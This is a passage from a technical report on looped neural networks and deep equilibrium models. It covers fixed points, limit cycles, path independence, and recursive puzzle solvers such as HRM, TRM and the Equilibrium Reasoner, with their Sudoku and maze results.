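Ivanitskiy and colleagues define search as considering possible future steps while choosing the next one, and contrast it with heuristics, which are learned shortcuts. They acknowledge that some methods fall in between. Dead-end filling doesn't look ahead, but it correctly solves every maze without loops, so it is more than a shortcut for familiar patterns. You could also argue that it is a search by elimination, because removing a square rules out every route through it. Even then, the objective would still have to be found, and plots of the output can't show whether there is one.

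### Correct answers without a fixed point

Knutson and colleagues identified the 2022 network's limit cycles by recording about 400 states after the first 3,000 iterations. Each state is a point in a space with too many dimensions to draw.

They used topological data analysis, which describes the shape of a set of points. Imagine a small ball around every point, with all the balls growing at the same rate. As they begin to overlap, they form clusters, and some clusters may surround a hole, as a ring does. The analysis counts the clusters (B0) and the holes (B1) that persist over a wide range of ball sizes, since accidental gaps soon close. This distinguishes three kinds of behaviour:

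- **Fixed point:** one cluster and no holes. The residual approaches zero.
- **Two-point cycle:** two clusters and no holes. The state jumps back and forth between two points, so the residual stays equal to the distance between them.
- **Two-loop cycle:** two clusters with a hole in each. The state alternates between two separate loops, and the residual varies around the distance between the loops.

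The residual alone is not enough to identify these shapes, because it measures how far the state moves, not where it goes. The table shows how many of 100 mazes of each size led to each behaviour.

| Maze size | Fixed point | Two-point cycle | Two-loop cycle | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 15 | 79 | 0 | 6 |
| 19×19 | 0 | 88 | 5 | 7 |
| 29×29 | 0 | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| 39×39 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 49×49 | 0 | 98 | 2 | 0 |
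| 59×59 | 0 | 98 | 2 | 0 |

Most of the "other" cases were a single loop. The first version of the study by Knutson and colleagues reported many more two-loop cycles, between 14 and 25 per 100 mazes at every size above 9×9. Whether a cycle counts as one loop or two may therefore depend on how it is analyzed.

The network can solve all of these mazes without its latent state settling because many latent states produce the same answer. The training loss depends only on the answer, so the state can keep moving among them. The square-root rule with a minus sign in front works the same way if the readout ignores the sign.

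A correct answer therefore doesn't require a fixed point. For this network, checking whether the answer has stopped changing makes more sense than waiting for the residual to reach zero. In ideal dead-end filling, one round without a change means the filling is finished. In a trained network, confidence may change gradually before a pixel flips, so waiting for several unchanged outputs in a row would be safer.

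*Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* asks whether similar motion in looped language models contributes to the calculation or just delays settling. In the maze network, the late cycles do not improve an answer that is already correct, but this doesn't show what the motion did earlier in the run.

A fixed point also does not guarantee a correct answer. The equilibrium model reached one on every 69×69 maze that Knutson and colleagues tested, but it got some of those mazes wrong.

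## Equilibrium models: the same answer from any starting state

The equilibrium model that Knutson and colleagues tested on mazes belongs to a family of networks whose output is a fixed point by definition. An ordinary recurrent-depth network runs for some number of iterations and may or may not have settled by then. A deep equilibrium model instead looks for a latent state s* that satisfies

s* = f(s*, x)

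and passes that state to the readout. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, introduced the design after observing that networks with repeated layers often converge anyway as the number of iterations grows.

### Finding the fixed point

Iterating is one way to find s*, but any method that solves the equation will do. Let g(s) = f(s, x) − s. This is zero exactly at a fixed point, so the task is to find a root of g. Bai and colleagues use Broyden's method, which repeats

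s ← s − αB g(s)

Here α is a step size, and B estimates the inverse of the Jacobian of g, the matrix of slopes of each number in g with respect to each number in s. B starts as −I, where I is the identity matrix, so with α = 1 the first step gives s + g(s) = f(s, x), an ordinary iteration. After each step, the method uses the changes in s and g to correct B, which usually helps later steps reach the root faster.

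A solver can also reach fixed points that iteration would move away from, such as 0 under s ← 2s. After Bai and colleagues had trained one of their transformers for 12 epochs, plain iteration tended to oscillate around the fixed point, while Broyden's method still converged to it.

### Training without storing the iterations

Training requires computing how the loss ℓ changes with the parameters θ. The usual method, backpropagation, works backwards through every iteration and needs all the intermediate states. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes that its memory use therefore grows in proportion to the number of iterations. Implicit differentiation needs only the final state.

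It relies on the fact that s* = f(s*, x) has to remain true when θ changes slightly. The change in θ affects f directly, and it also moves s*, which is an input to f. With J as the Jacobian of f with respect to the state, taken at s*, this gives

ds*/dθ = J · ds*/dθ + ∂f/∂θ

Solving for ds*/dθ and multiplying by the effect of s* on the loss gives the training gradient:

dℓ/dθ = (∂ℓ/∂s*) · (I − J)⁻¹ · (∂f/∂θ)

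- ∂f/∂θ is the effect of the parameters on a single application of the block, with the state held at s*.
- (I − J)⁻¹ converts that one-step effect into the effect on the fixed point. If iteration converges near s*, it equals I + J + J² + …, with one term for each further pass through the block.
- ∂ℓ/∂s* is the effect of the fixed point on the loss, by way of the readout.

For example, the rule s ← (s + w)/2 has its fixed point at w. J and ∂f/∂w are both 1/2, so the last two factors multiply to 2 × 1/2 = 1. This is correct, because raising w by 0.1 raises the fixed point by 0.1. After that change, iterating from the old fixed point raises the state by 0.05, then by another 0.025, and so on, for a total of 0.1.

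The starting state, the number of iterations and the solver do not appear in the formula. In a real network, I − J is too large to invert, so Bai and colleagues solve an equivalent linear system, again with Broyden's method. Later researchers replaced the inverse with approximations that take less computation.

On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text with over 100 million words, Bai and colleagues compared a 70-layer network with an equilibrium version that had the same number of parameters. The equilibrium version used 3.3 GB of memory in training, compared with 24.7 GB for the layered network, and predicted words with almost the same accuracy. But it took 2.4 times as long to train and 1.6 times as long to run. When memory is plentiful, a plain network can be a better choice. In *Revisiting Implicit Models* (2023), plain networks with repeated layers were faster and more accurate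 than equilibrium models at classifying small images.

### The path independence hypothesis

Bai and colleagues were mainly interested in language modelling and memory use. In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) asked what allows such a network to solve harder problems by running longer. They use "equilibrium model" broadly, to include networks that simply iterate and are trained by backpropagation.

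A network is path independent on an input if it settles into the same behaviour, either a fixed point or a limit cycle, from any starting state. For example, repeatedly applying the rule s ← (s + 1)/2 brings any starting value toward 1, so the rule is path independent. The rule s ← s + 1 is not, because its result depends on the starting value and the number of steps.

Anil and colleagues compare gradient descent on a bowl-shaped function with a weather simulation. Gradient descent moves toward the bottom of the bowl from any starting point, so when the bowl's shape slows progress, more steps make up for it. Running a weather simulation for longer produces a forecast for a later day, not a better forecast for tomorrow. They hypothesize that, among networks that fit the training data, path-independent ones are better at turning extra iterations into accuracy on harder problems.

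This is plausible because a path-independent network only has to learn which endpoint to reach. Knutson and colleagues add that a fixed-point condition can describe the solution in the same way at any level of difficulty. If a larger maze needs 500 iterations and the network has run for 30, the remaining 470 still lead towards the same endpoint. The state of a path-dependent network, however, may go anywhere once the network runs for more iterations than were used in training.

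The block also has to receive x at every iteration. Otherwise the problem affects only the starting state, and a path-independent network would give every problem the same answer. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) proves that, for almost all parameter settings, a network without this repeated input has only a countable set of isolated fixed points. The problem can then only select one of these points. This selection would also be hard to learn, because the input's influence on the final state shrinks exponentially as the network converges to an attractor. In the paper's experiments, looped transformers without the repeated input solved none of the 512-bit prefix-sum strings.

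### Measuring path independence

Nobody can test every starting state, so Anil and colleagues sample some informative ones. Their asymptotic alignment score works as follows for two problems, x1 and x2:

1. Run the network on each problem from its usual start and record the final states, s1 and s2.
2. Run it on x1 again, starting from s2, and on x2 again, starting from s1.
3. For each problem, compare its two final states, u and v, by their cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), and average the results.

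A score of 1 means that the final states point in the same direction. Cosine similarity ignores the size of the states, so scores can be compared between networks. The method resembles Bansal and colleagues' earlier test, which switched mazes midway, but it compares latent states instead of answers. Its starting points are states that the network reaches in practice, and they are far from random noise.

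To check the score, Anil and colleagues used an optimization method to search for starting states that would change the result most. They ran the search on networks with high and low scores, using 13×13 mazes and 64-bit strings.

| Task | Score before | Accuracy before | Score after search | Accuracy after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, path-dependent network | 0.32 | 87.1% | 0.09 | 0% |
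| Mazes, path-independent network | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Strings, path-dependent network | 0.62 | 66.7% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Strings, path-independent network | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

A failed search does not prove that no bad start exists, but these results suggest that the score measures the right thing.

This measure could still be misleading for a network with large cycles. Under the square-root rule with a minus sign, runs starting from 1 and −1 reach the same cycle but are always at opposite points on it, so their cosine similarity is −1 even though the rule is path independent. This mattered little for the maze networks that Anil and colleagues examined, because the steps in their cycles were only about 0.5% to 1.5% of the size of the state.

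### The correlation with accuracy

The main tasks were prefix sums and mazes, and networks trained on 32-bit strings and 9×9 mazes. In three supplementary tasks, networks recognized blurred digits, inverted matrices, and copied the values attached to the connections in a graph. The digits were slightly blurred in training and very blurred in the test, the test matrices were ones for which small errors have larger effects, and the test graphs were larger.

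For prefix sums, the researchers trained 12 networks for each combination of solver and gradient method they compared. The 12 differed in the number of training iterations (6 or 32), the learning rate and whether they used a technique for rescaling the weights. The tests used strings of 16 to 256 bits and up to 512 solver iterations.

Networks with higher alignment scores were more accurate. This also held within each string length, provided that the networks ran for enough iterations. Networks with low scores tended to get worse when they ran for longer, even on problems of the training size. The same relationship held for mazes and the three supplementary tasks.

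These comparisons cannot show whether path independence causes higher accuracy. A poor learning rate, for instance, might make a network both path dependent and inaccurate. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that an unobserved factor could explain the correlation.

They also found that among prefix-sum networks that were path independent on most inputs, low alignment on an input usually went with a wrong answer, so the score could serve as a warning when the right answer is unknown. Nearly all of these low scores came from runs in which the solver diverged. The residual is also large in such runs, but alignment is more useful because it stays high in limit cycles with correct answers.

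### Changing path independence on purpose

To get closer to a causal answer, Anil and colleagues retrained 12 prefix-sum networks that used plain iteration and backpropagation. They kept everything else the same and made one of three changes:

- **Mixed starts:** About half of the training examples started from zero, as in the tests, and the others from random noise.
- **Random depth:** The number of iterations varied from one training step to the next, between 3 and 63 for half of the networks and between 32 and 64 for the rest.
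- **Alignment penalty:** An extra term in the loss grew when runs on the same input from three random starts ended in similar states.

The first two changes raised both the alignment scores and the accuracy, on strings of the training length and on longer ones. The penalty lowered both. Some of the networks with mixed starts were trained with only six iterations, and after six iterations they did poorly even on 32-bit strings. With many more iterations, they reached perfect accuracy on those strings and nearly perfect accuracy on 64-bit ones. They had evidently learned an update that leads to the answer, even though they hadn't reached it in training.

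This is better evidence than the correlation, but none of the three changes affects path independence alone. Random depth resembles progressive loss, since both train the block to work at many stages. That might improve extrapolation even if the endpoint still depended on the starting state. The penalty takes network capacity away from the main task, which could by itself lower accuracy. All three changes were tested on a single task with small convolutional networks.

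The benefit may not carry over to language models. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) compared random starting states with starting from the encoded text in a looped model with 730 million parameters. With random starts, scores rose by more than one point on two benchmarks and fell by more than one point on four. The paper did not measure path independence or run the model for more iterations than in training, so it does not directly test the hypothesis. Geiping and colleagues, who also train with random starts, report that their language model is path independent.

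### Why a unique fixed point is sufficient but not necessary

If a network converges to a fixed point from every starting state, it is path independent exactly when it has only one fixed point. If there is only one, every run must end at it, but with two, a run that started at either would stay there, and the results would differ.

A contraction guarantees both conditions, but other updates can meet them too. *Positive concave deep equilibrium models* (2024) describes a class of networks that can have a unique fixed point even when the update is not a contraction. The square-root rule on positive numbers is a simpler example.

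Having only one fixed point does not guarantee the same answer from every starting state, because the iteration may not converge to it. For example, the rule s ← −s has only one fixed point, 0, but a run from 3 alternates between 3 and −3, and a run from 5 alternates between 5 and −5.

Path independence also doesn't require a fixed point. With a minus sign, the square-root rule leads to the same cycle from every start except 0, even though it has no real fixed point. A fixed point would have to satisfy s = −(s + a/s)/2, which requires s² = −a/3.

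Trained networks can also be path independent and still end in cycles. One of the maze networks studied by Anil and colleagues had an alignment score of 0.99 and solved over 99.9% of mazes with either plain iteration or Broyden's method, but the two methods ended in different cycles. So the endpoint may depend on the solver even when it doesn't depend on the starting state. Some networks trained with Broyden's method had trouble reaching fixed points when the researchers switched to plain iteration.

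A network doesn't have to converge during training. One equilibrium model, trained with an approximate gradient, still had a residual of 11.83 after up to 40 solver steps on 9×9 mazes. With up to 400 steps on 25×25 mazes, the same model had a residual of 0.016 and an accuracy of 99.88%.

### Path independence and correct answers

For a given input, a path-independent network reaches the same result from any starting state, but that result can be wrong. The rule s ← 3, for example, is path independent but gives 3 for every input. A network that gave the output of dead-end filling from every starting state would be wrong on mazes with loops.

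Anil and colleagues had trained the equilibrium maze solver that Knutson and colleagues tested, using both mixed starts and varying numbers of iterations. It settled but made mistakes on the largest mazes, while the 2022 network solved them all despite its cycles. The equilibrium model's accuracy was the same after 1,000 and 3,000 iterations, so more computation would not have helped. You could defend the hypothesis by arguing that the equilibrium model might not have been path independent on the largest mazes, since reaching a fixed point from one start doesn't show that it would reach the same one from others.

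That defence does not apply to the networks that Bear and colleagues forced to be contractions. All of these are path independent by design, including the many that learned only trivial solutions to small mazes, so something else must explain why only some of them extrapolate.

*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* found a similar limit in looped transformers. In three experiments, each with 16 training runs that differed only in random seed, path-independence scores did not predict which runs would work on longer inputs, but a measure of when each part of the answer stops changing did. In a network that works along a string step by step, for example, this time grows in proportion to the string's length. The paper argues that measurements of the settled state miss the earlier iterations, in which the network computes the answer.

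I think the evidence supports a narrower claim than the hypothesis. Path independence helps a network iterate longer without drifting from its answer, but the network must also have learned a rule that converges to the correct answer on harder problems.

*Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) trains on puzzles with random starts and noise to try to make correct endpoints easier to reach. But wrong endpoints can also be stable. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) describes a puzzle solver with both a correct and an incorrect attractor, where the starting state determines which one it reaches. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) found wrong Sudoku answers that usually persisted even after large disturbances to the latent state.

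## Small puzzle solvers trained to settle on a solution

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced HRM, the puzzle solver with both a correct and an incorrect attractor. HRM has 27 million parameters, far fewer than a typical language model, and learned to solve hard Sudoku puzzles from 1,000 examples. Other researchers have since built smaller and more accurate solvers along the same lines. They disagree about whether these networks work because they settle on fixed points.

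Most of these solvers use the same tests. Sudoku-Extreme has 1,000 training puzzles and about 423,000 test puzzles, each with a single solution, and an answer counts only if all 81 cells are right. Shuffling the digits and rearranging the grid in ways that keep each puzzle valid expands the training set to about a million examples. Maze-Hard has 1,000 training mazes and 1,000 test mazes, each 30×30 with a shortest path of more than 110 steps. In ARC-AGI, the solver has to work out a rule from two or three pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

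### How the Hierarchical Reasoning Model works

HRM has two latent states, and a separate four-layer transformer updates each one. The fast state changes and receives the input x at every step. The slow state changes once after every few fast updates and does not receive x directly. The readout uses only the slow state.

Wang and colleagues chose this design because ordinary recurrent networks often settle early, after which further iterations do nothing. In HRM, the fast state moves towards a fixed point that depends on the slow state. When the slow state changes, the fixed point moves and the fast state starts converging again. They found that the fast state's residual jumped after each slow update, while the slow state converged steadily.

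Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Update the fast state twice and the slow state once, then do the same again.
2. Read out an answer, compute its error and adjust the parameters immediately.
3. Start the next round from the current latent state, but treat that state as a constant, so that no gradients flow back into the earlier round.

This procedure is called deep supervision. Like progressive loss for the maze networks, it teaches the network to improve a partly finished answer. A puzzle gets at most 16 rounds in training and always 16 in tests. A small extra output predicts whether to stop, and training moves on to another puzzle when it predicts stopping. On Sudoku-Extreme this happens after fewer than two rounds on average.

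Within a round, gradients pass through only the last update of each module. Wang and colleagues justify this as implicit differentiation that keeps only the first term of the series for (I − J)⁻¹. This justification requires the states to be near a fixed point.

### Where the gains come from

HRM solved 55.0% of Sudoku-Extreme and 74.5% of Maze-Hard, and scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1. A network of the same size that predicts the answer directly solved none of the Sudokus or mazes and scored 21.0% on ARC-AGI-1.

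The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested which parts of HRM contributed to its accuracy. Most of the benefit came from repeating rounds with deep supervision, which raised accuracy from 19% to 39%, according to *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025). The two-speed hierarchy raised it only from 35.7% to 39.0%.

Jolicoeur-Martineau also doubted that HRM gets close to a fixed point in training, because each round makes only four updates before the ones with gradients. In Wang and colleagues' plots, the slow state's residual stayed well above zero even with a much longer schedule. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* reports measurements that support this doubt. With a numerical solver, the researchers found a fixed point that gives the correct solution for 55.2% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, which is close to HRM's accuracy. But HRM's own iterations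 took a median of 1,032 layer applications to get near that point. This is 43 rounds of 24 applications each, far more than the 16 rounds used in training.

Jolicoeur-Martineau's own design, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), does without the fixed-point argument. It has an answer state y and a working state z, and a single two-layer network updates both:

z ← f(x, y, z), six times

y ← f(y, z), once

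Reading out y gives a completed grid, while z does not correspond to an answer. Each round repeats this cycle three times, and gradients pass through the entire last cycle. A round therefore has 21 passes through the network, or 42 layers, and 16 rounds have 672 layers.

With 5 million parameters, TRM solved 87.4% of Sudoku-Extreme. Jolicoeur-Martineau then changed one part of the design at a time:

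| Version of TRM | Sudoku-Extreme (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 87.4 |
| Separate networks for y and z | 82.4 |
| Four layers, with fewer updates of z | 79.5 |
| Seven latent states instead of two | 77.6 |
| Attention between cells instead of fixed learned weights | 74.7 |
| Two cycles per round, with two updates of z in each | 73.7 |
| One latent state | 71.9 |
| Gradients through the last updates only, as in HRM | 56.5 |

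The change in how the gradient is computed made the largest difference, since TRM barely did better than HRM when it used HRM's shortcut. Replacing the loop with a fixed-point solver slowed training and lowered accuracy, and Jolicoeur-Martineau concluded that convergence to a fixed point is not essential. The four-layer version probably did worse because 1,000 puzzles are too few to train a larger network.

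The best layer depends on the task. The version with fixed weights between positions solved no Maze-Hard mazes, while a 7-million-parameter version with attention solved 85.3% of them and scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1. The ARC scores of both HRM and TRM rely partly on voting, in which the model answers 1,000 transformed copies of each puzzle and submits the most common answers.

*Equilibrium Reasoners*, a May 2026 paper, adds the features of these solvers one at a time and tests them on Sudoku-Extreme. A feed-forward network with 42 separate blocks solved 2.6% of test puzzles. Reusing two blocks to reach the same depth raised this to 32.6%, although both networks fitted about 94% of the training puzzles. Sixteen rounds with deep supervision then raised test accuracy to 74.7%, a second latent state to 76.5%, and learned halting during training to 84.8%.

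The timing of the parameter updates strongly affected accuracy. When the researchers computed an error after every round but adjusted the parameters only at the end, accuracy was 47.1%, compared with 74.7% when they adjusted them after each round. Their explanation is that with updates after each round, the network always continues from states its current parameters can reach. Halting training on a puzzle as soon as the answer was correct cut accuracy to 13.6%, because the network then trained on little more than single rounds.

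The second latent state helped when training backpropagated through only part of each round but hurt when it backpropagated through the whole round, so Jolicoeur-Martineau's large gain from two states may not carry over to other training methods.

### Solutions as attractors

*Equilibrium Reasoners* proposes that these networks generalize when training makes the correct solution to each puzzle an attractor. Running the network longer would then reduce the residual and correct the answer at the same time. The paper counts small cycles and other stable regions as attractors, so Jolicoeur-Martineau's objection that the residual never reaches zero does not refute its claim.

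If this is right, the arrangement of attractors determines what extra computation can achieve. If no attractor gives the correct answer, extra computation doesn't help. Trying several starting states improves the odds if correct and incorrect attractors compete, or if a correct attractor exists but few starts lead to it. If nearly every start leads to the correct attractor, a single run only needs enough iterations. The researchers ran 512 random starts on a set of 256 Sudokus and found examples of all these situations.

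They modified TRM's training in two ways to make correct attractors easier to reach. TRM always begins from the same latent state, so training does little to shape what happens elsewhere. The Equilibrium Reasoner (EqR) begins from random states instead. It also adds a little noise at every update:

s ← s + 0.95 · (f(s, x) − s) + 0.01 · ε

Here ε is a fresh vector of random numbers. The noise can push the state out of a weak attractor, and the factor 0.95 makes each step slightly smaller than the update the network computes.

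For mazes, the researchers built a new dataset, Maze-Unique, in which every maze has only one route. Most Maze-Hard mazes have several equally short routes, but only one is marked correct. A network that settles on another shortest route gets no credit, and training pushes it away from a valid solution. Models trained on Maze-Hard gained nothing from extra rounds.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The Universal Reasoning Model is a related design from 2025.

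| Model | Rounds | Random starts | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, 64 layers | – | – | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| HRM | 16 | – | 55.0 | 0.3 |
| Universal Reasoning Model | 16 | – | 77.6 | 51.4 |
| TRM | 16 | – | 84.8 | 44.9 |
| TRM trained with random starts | 16 | 1 | 86.0 | 68.6 |
| EqR | 16 | 1 | 86.4 | 82.2 |
| EqR | 64 | 1 | 93.0 | 88.9 |
| EqR | 64 | 128 | 99.8 | 93.0 |

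The new training made little difference on Sudoku before the extra computation, but it nearly doubled accuracy on mazes. The maze baselines are weaker than usual because the researchers shrank all the networks to make the effect of extra rounds visible. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* trained HRM and TRM at their usual sizes on the same kind of maze and got 51.9% and 58.0%. EqR still does better, but we can't infer much about HRM's design from its 0.3%.

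*Proximal Targets* (2026) handles puzzles with multiple solutions by changing the training target. On Sudokus with 19 clues and more than 10,000 solutions, a conventional solver starts from the network's current draft and finds a valid grid, which becomes the target for the next pass. In one example, the solver changed 54 cells of the first draft, then 21, 8 and finally none. Once a draft is valid, it becomes its own target, so the network learns to leave it unchanged. The paper attributes convergence to these targets, not to the update being a contraction.

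### More rounds or more starts

More rounds bring a run closer to whichever attractor it is approaching. Running the network from more starting points gives it more chances to approach the right attractor, but this helps little until each run has had about four rounds.

*Equilibrium Reasoners* compares running more rounds with running more starts on a random sample of 2,048 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. With one start, accuracy rose from 84.3% after 16 rounds to 90.9% after 64 and 96.1% after 1,024. With 128 starts of 64 rounds each, accuracy was 97.9%, but this took eight times as much computation as the single run of 1,024 rounds. If EqR were fully path independent, all 128 runs on a puzzle would give the same answer, and the extra starts would not improve accuracy.

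The 97.9% is hard to reconcile with the 99.8% reported for the full test set at the same budget. A network that fails on 0.2% of puzzles should fail on about four in a random sample of 2,048, not 43. The two figures may come from different versions of the network or different ways of choosing an answer. Extra computation clearly helps in both cases, but 99.8% may be an overestimate.

To pick one answer from many runs, EqR averages each run's residual over the last three rounds and uses the answer from the run with the smallest average. This was usually at least as accurate as a majority vote over the same number of runs. But for the original TRM, choosing by residual could be less accurate than voting, because some of the runs with the smallest residuals had settled on wrong answers.

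### How often a settled answer is wrong

A small residual guarantees a correct answer only under strict conditions. Suppose the update is a contraction with factor k in the region around a fixed point, and every state within distance d of that point gives the same answer. If the residual is below (1 − k)d, the current state also gives that answer. But the fixed point has to be correct, and the residual does not measure that.

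EqR also has some failures of this kind. It reaches 93.0% on Maze-Unique by choosing the run with the lowest residual out of 128, so in 7% of the mazes the most settled run had the wrong answer.

*Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* measures the problem more directly in two networks, the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM) and the paper's own Quotient Recurrent Reasoner (QRR), which both stop when their residual stays small. QRR groups the numbers at each position into pairs and treats each pair as a point on a plane. Its readout and residual both ignore any rotation shared by all the pairs at a position, so a state that keeps rotating this way can count as settled. QRR also has momentum, so each update carries over part of the previous one.

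| Network | Task | Runs that settled (%) | Wrong answers among settled runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPRM | Sudoku-Extreme | 100.0 | 8.9 |
| FPRM with momentum | Sudoku-Extreme | 100.0 | 23.0 |
| QRR | Sudoku-Extreme | 98.0 | 0.1 |
| FPRM | Maze-Unique | 96.4 | 1.8 |
| QRR | Maze-Unique | 98.0 | 1.5 |

On Sudoku, the error rate among settled answers ranges from one in a thousand to almost one in four. FPRM settles on every puzzle, including those it gets wrong, so its stopping rule can't be used to detect mistakes. QRR usually doesn't settle when it fails on a Sudoku. Anyone using the residual as a sign of correctness has to check that it works for each network and task.

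*When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) ran recursive puzzle models for 512 rounds instead of the usual 16. The models solved some puzzles within the first 16 rounds and others much later, but in both cases the latent state's movement dropped sharply after the solution appeared. This drop explains why the residual is useful for deciding when to stop.

### When the first guess is already close

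*Solve the Loop* (May 2026) introduced Attractor Models, which start from a guess at the answer, whereas the solvers above start from a state that contains no information about the puzzle. An ordinary transformer backbone processes the input once to produce this guess in latent form. A separate block then refines the guess towards a fixed point, receiving the original version at every step, until the residual is small relative to the state. A numerical solver speeds up convergence, and training uses the same gradient shortcut as HRM.

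An Attractor Model with 27 million parameters solved 91.4% of Sudoku-Extreme and 93.1% of Maze-Hard. The 7-million-parameter version solved only 54.3% and 46.7%, according to a comparison in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, 2026). TRM, by contrast, had done worse with a larger network, so the advantage of tiny networks seems to depend on the design.

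During training, the backbone's proposal moves closer to the fixed point, which the paper calls equilibrium internalization. Eventually the proposal is so close that removing the refinement barely lowers accuracy. The training loss doesn't directly reward this. It probably happens because the error at the fixed point is also used to train the backbone, which gradually learns to produce what the refinement would have produced.

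The iterations then serve mainly to train the backbone. The paper describes this effect in models trained to predict the next token, and it may be weaker on hard puzzles. Without the refinement, an Attractor Model is an ordinary network with a fixed number of layers, so it has the depth limit described at the beginning of this report. A backbone can learn to predict the result of a short refinement more easily than that of one that takes thousands of dependent steps.

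### Improving for 20,000 layers

Li and colleagues designed InfiLoop, which they presented in October 2026, to prevent overthinking, and it keeps solving more puzzles over very long runs. In one experiment, they trained TRM and InfiLoop on the same schedule, then ran both for far longer. TRM's accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme peaked at 62.2% after 468 layers and fell to 58.1% after 1,872. Among puzzles that both networks had solved, TRM lost 19.7% of its solutions within 36 further updates, while InfiLoop lost none.

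An ordinary loop replaces the old state with the new one. InfiLoop treats the new state, c, as a candidate and moves only part of the way towards it:

s ← s + γ(c − s), with γ = e / (βD + e)

The network computes a learned score for each candidate, and e is the exponential of that score. D is the sum of e over earlier candidates, with older ones discounted by a learned factor β of about 0.44. If all candidates had the same score, γ would settle at 0.56. A candidate that scored 2 points higher than the ones before it would have a γ of 0.90 and almost replace the old state.

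γ averaged about 0.40 while the network was still working on a puzzle, jumped to 0.91 at the update that completed the solution, and fell to 0.56 within six more updates. Candidates with fully correct grids had a median score of 7.25, compared with 2.75 for grids with 20 wrong cells. Li and colleagues describe this as self-verification that emerged in training, since they never gave the scorer information about which grids were correct. Removing the score lowered accuracy by 6 to 7 points. But the score may measure something that usually accompanies a correct grid, such as confidence, rather than whether the grid follows the rules of Sudoku.

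| Layers | InfiLoop (%) | FPRM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,872 | 90.9 | – |
| 3,744 | 92.4 | 90.1 |
| 24,960 | 92.74 | 91.63 |

InfiLoop does still improve beyond 20,000 layers, but very slowly. The last step in the table uses nearly seven times as much computation for a third of a percentage point. (Its headline score of 97.9% comes from a separate evaluation of the complete system.)

TRM doesn't always deteriorate over long runs. When Li and colleagues retrained it with the published recipe, it solved 73.6% of the test set under the standard procedure and 83.65% of a sample after 24,960 layers. The drops in accuracy in their first experiment therefore depend on how TRM was trained as well as on how it passes its state from one iteration to the next.

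### Each round as an improvement on the last

Asadulaev, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) study how each round changes TRM's answer, rather than whether TRM converges. Their paper, *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 and borrows an idea from reinforcement learning. A policy assigns a probability to each possible action, and policy improvement shifts probability towards actions that do better than average. In TRM, the possible answers correspond to actions.

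Reading out the answer state before and after a round gives two sets of probabilities. The improvement score of an answer is the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one. Suppose the correct digit in a Sudoku cell is 5:

| Digit | Before | After | Improvement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.51 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.69 |

The average score, weighted by the new probabilities, is 0.19. The correct digit scores higher than that, so pushing the probabilities further in the same direction would make it more likely. Asadulaev and colleagues prove that amplifying a round's change reduces the error exactly when the correct answer scores above the average, and increases it when the correct answer scores below.

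Researchers can use this to identify rounds that do not help, but only if they know the correct answer. It is also weaker evidence about TRM's inner workings than the title suggests. Researchers can calculate improvement scores for any change from one set of probabilities to another, even a change for the worse, and even if TRM contains no separate estimate of how good each answer is. Calling the change an improvement assumes that the new probabilities favour good answers.

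Asadulaev and colleagues call steps that fail to improve the answer dead compute. To reduce it, they give each round its own target. The first target is the correct answer with many cells masked or replaced, and later targets have fewer and fewer errors. A network trained this way used 18 passes instead of TRM's 336 and scored 40.0% on ARC-AGI-1, almost the same as the 40.4% they obtained with TRM. On a puzzle about placing queens on a chessboard, the two methods were equally accurate.

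TRM's extra passes did help, though. When Asadulaev and colleagues shortened each of its rounds without changing the targets, its ARC-AGI-1 score fell to 27.1%. TRM needs many passes because of how it learns, and better targets can teach a network to do similar work in fewer. On Sudoku, however, the new method used the same number of passes as TRM, reached a similar final score and took longer to learn.

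### Finished answers and unfinished states

Some of the remaining iterations are unnecessary because the answer is complete before the latent state settles. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* attributes part of the delay to oscillations that shrink only slightly with each swing. Near a solution, FPRM's state flips back and forth along one direction, while HRM's spirals. These oscillations also disturb the rest of the state, which would otherwise settle sooner.

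The researchers tested this by removing the oscillation once from a state close to the solution, then letting the network continue. FPRM settled in about a quarter less time and gave the same answer. But accuracy fell when they suppressed the oscillation throughout the run, including before the answer had stabilized, which suggests that the oscillation can be useful early on and only cause delay later.

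QRR avoids much of the delay because motion that has no effect on the answer doesn't count towards its residual. On Sudoku-Extreme it stopped after a median of 27 steps, compared with 122 for FPRM, and a typical puzzle took 1.9 seconds instead of 5.4. A few puzzles still needed hundreds of steps. EqR has a similar spread. With a limit of 1,024 rounds and a learned halting rule, it used an average of 59 rounds and lost less than one point of accuracy.

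Looped language models often settle on an output even earlier. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) examined eight of them and found that in six, the choice of token was already final after the first iteration for 76% to 89% of generated tokens. Many tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, so an average over all of them can hide the few that need more iterations.

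## Huginn: a language model that can loop its middle layers for longer

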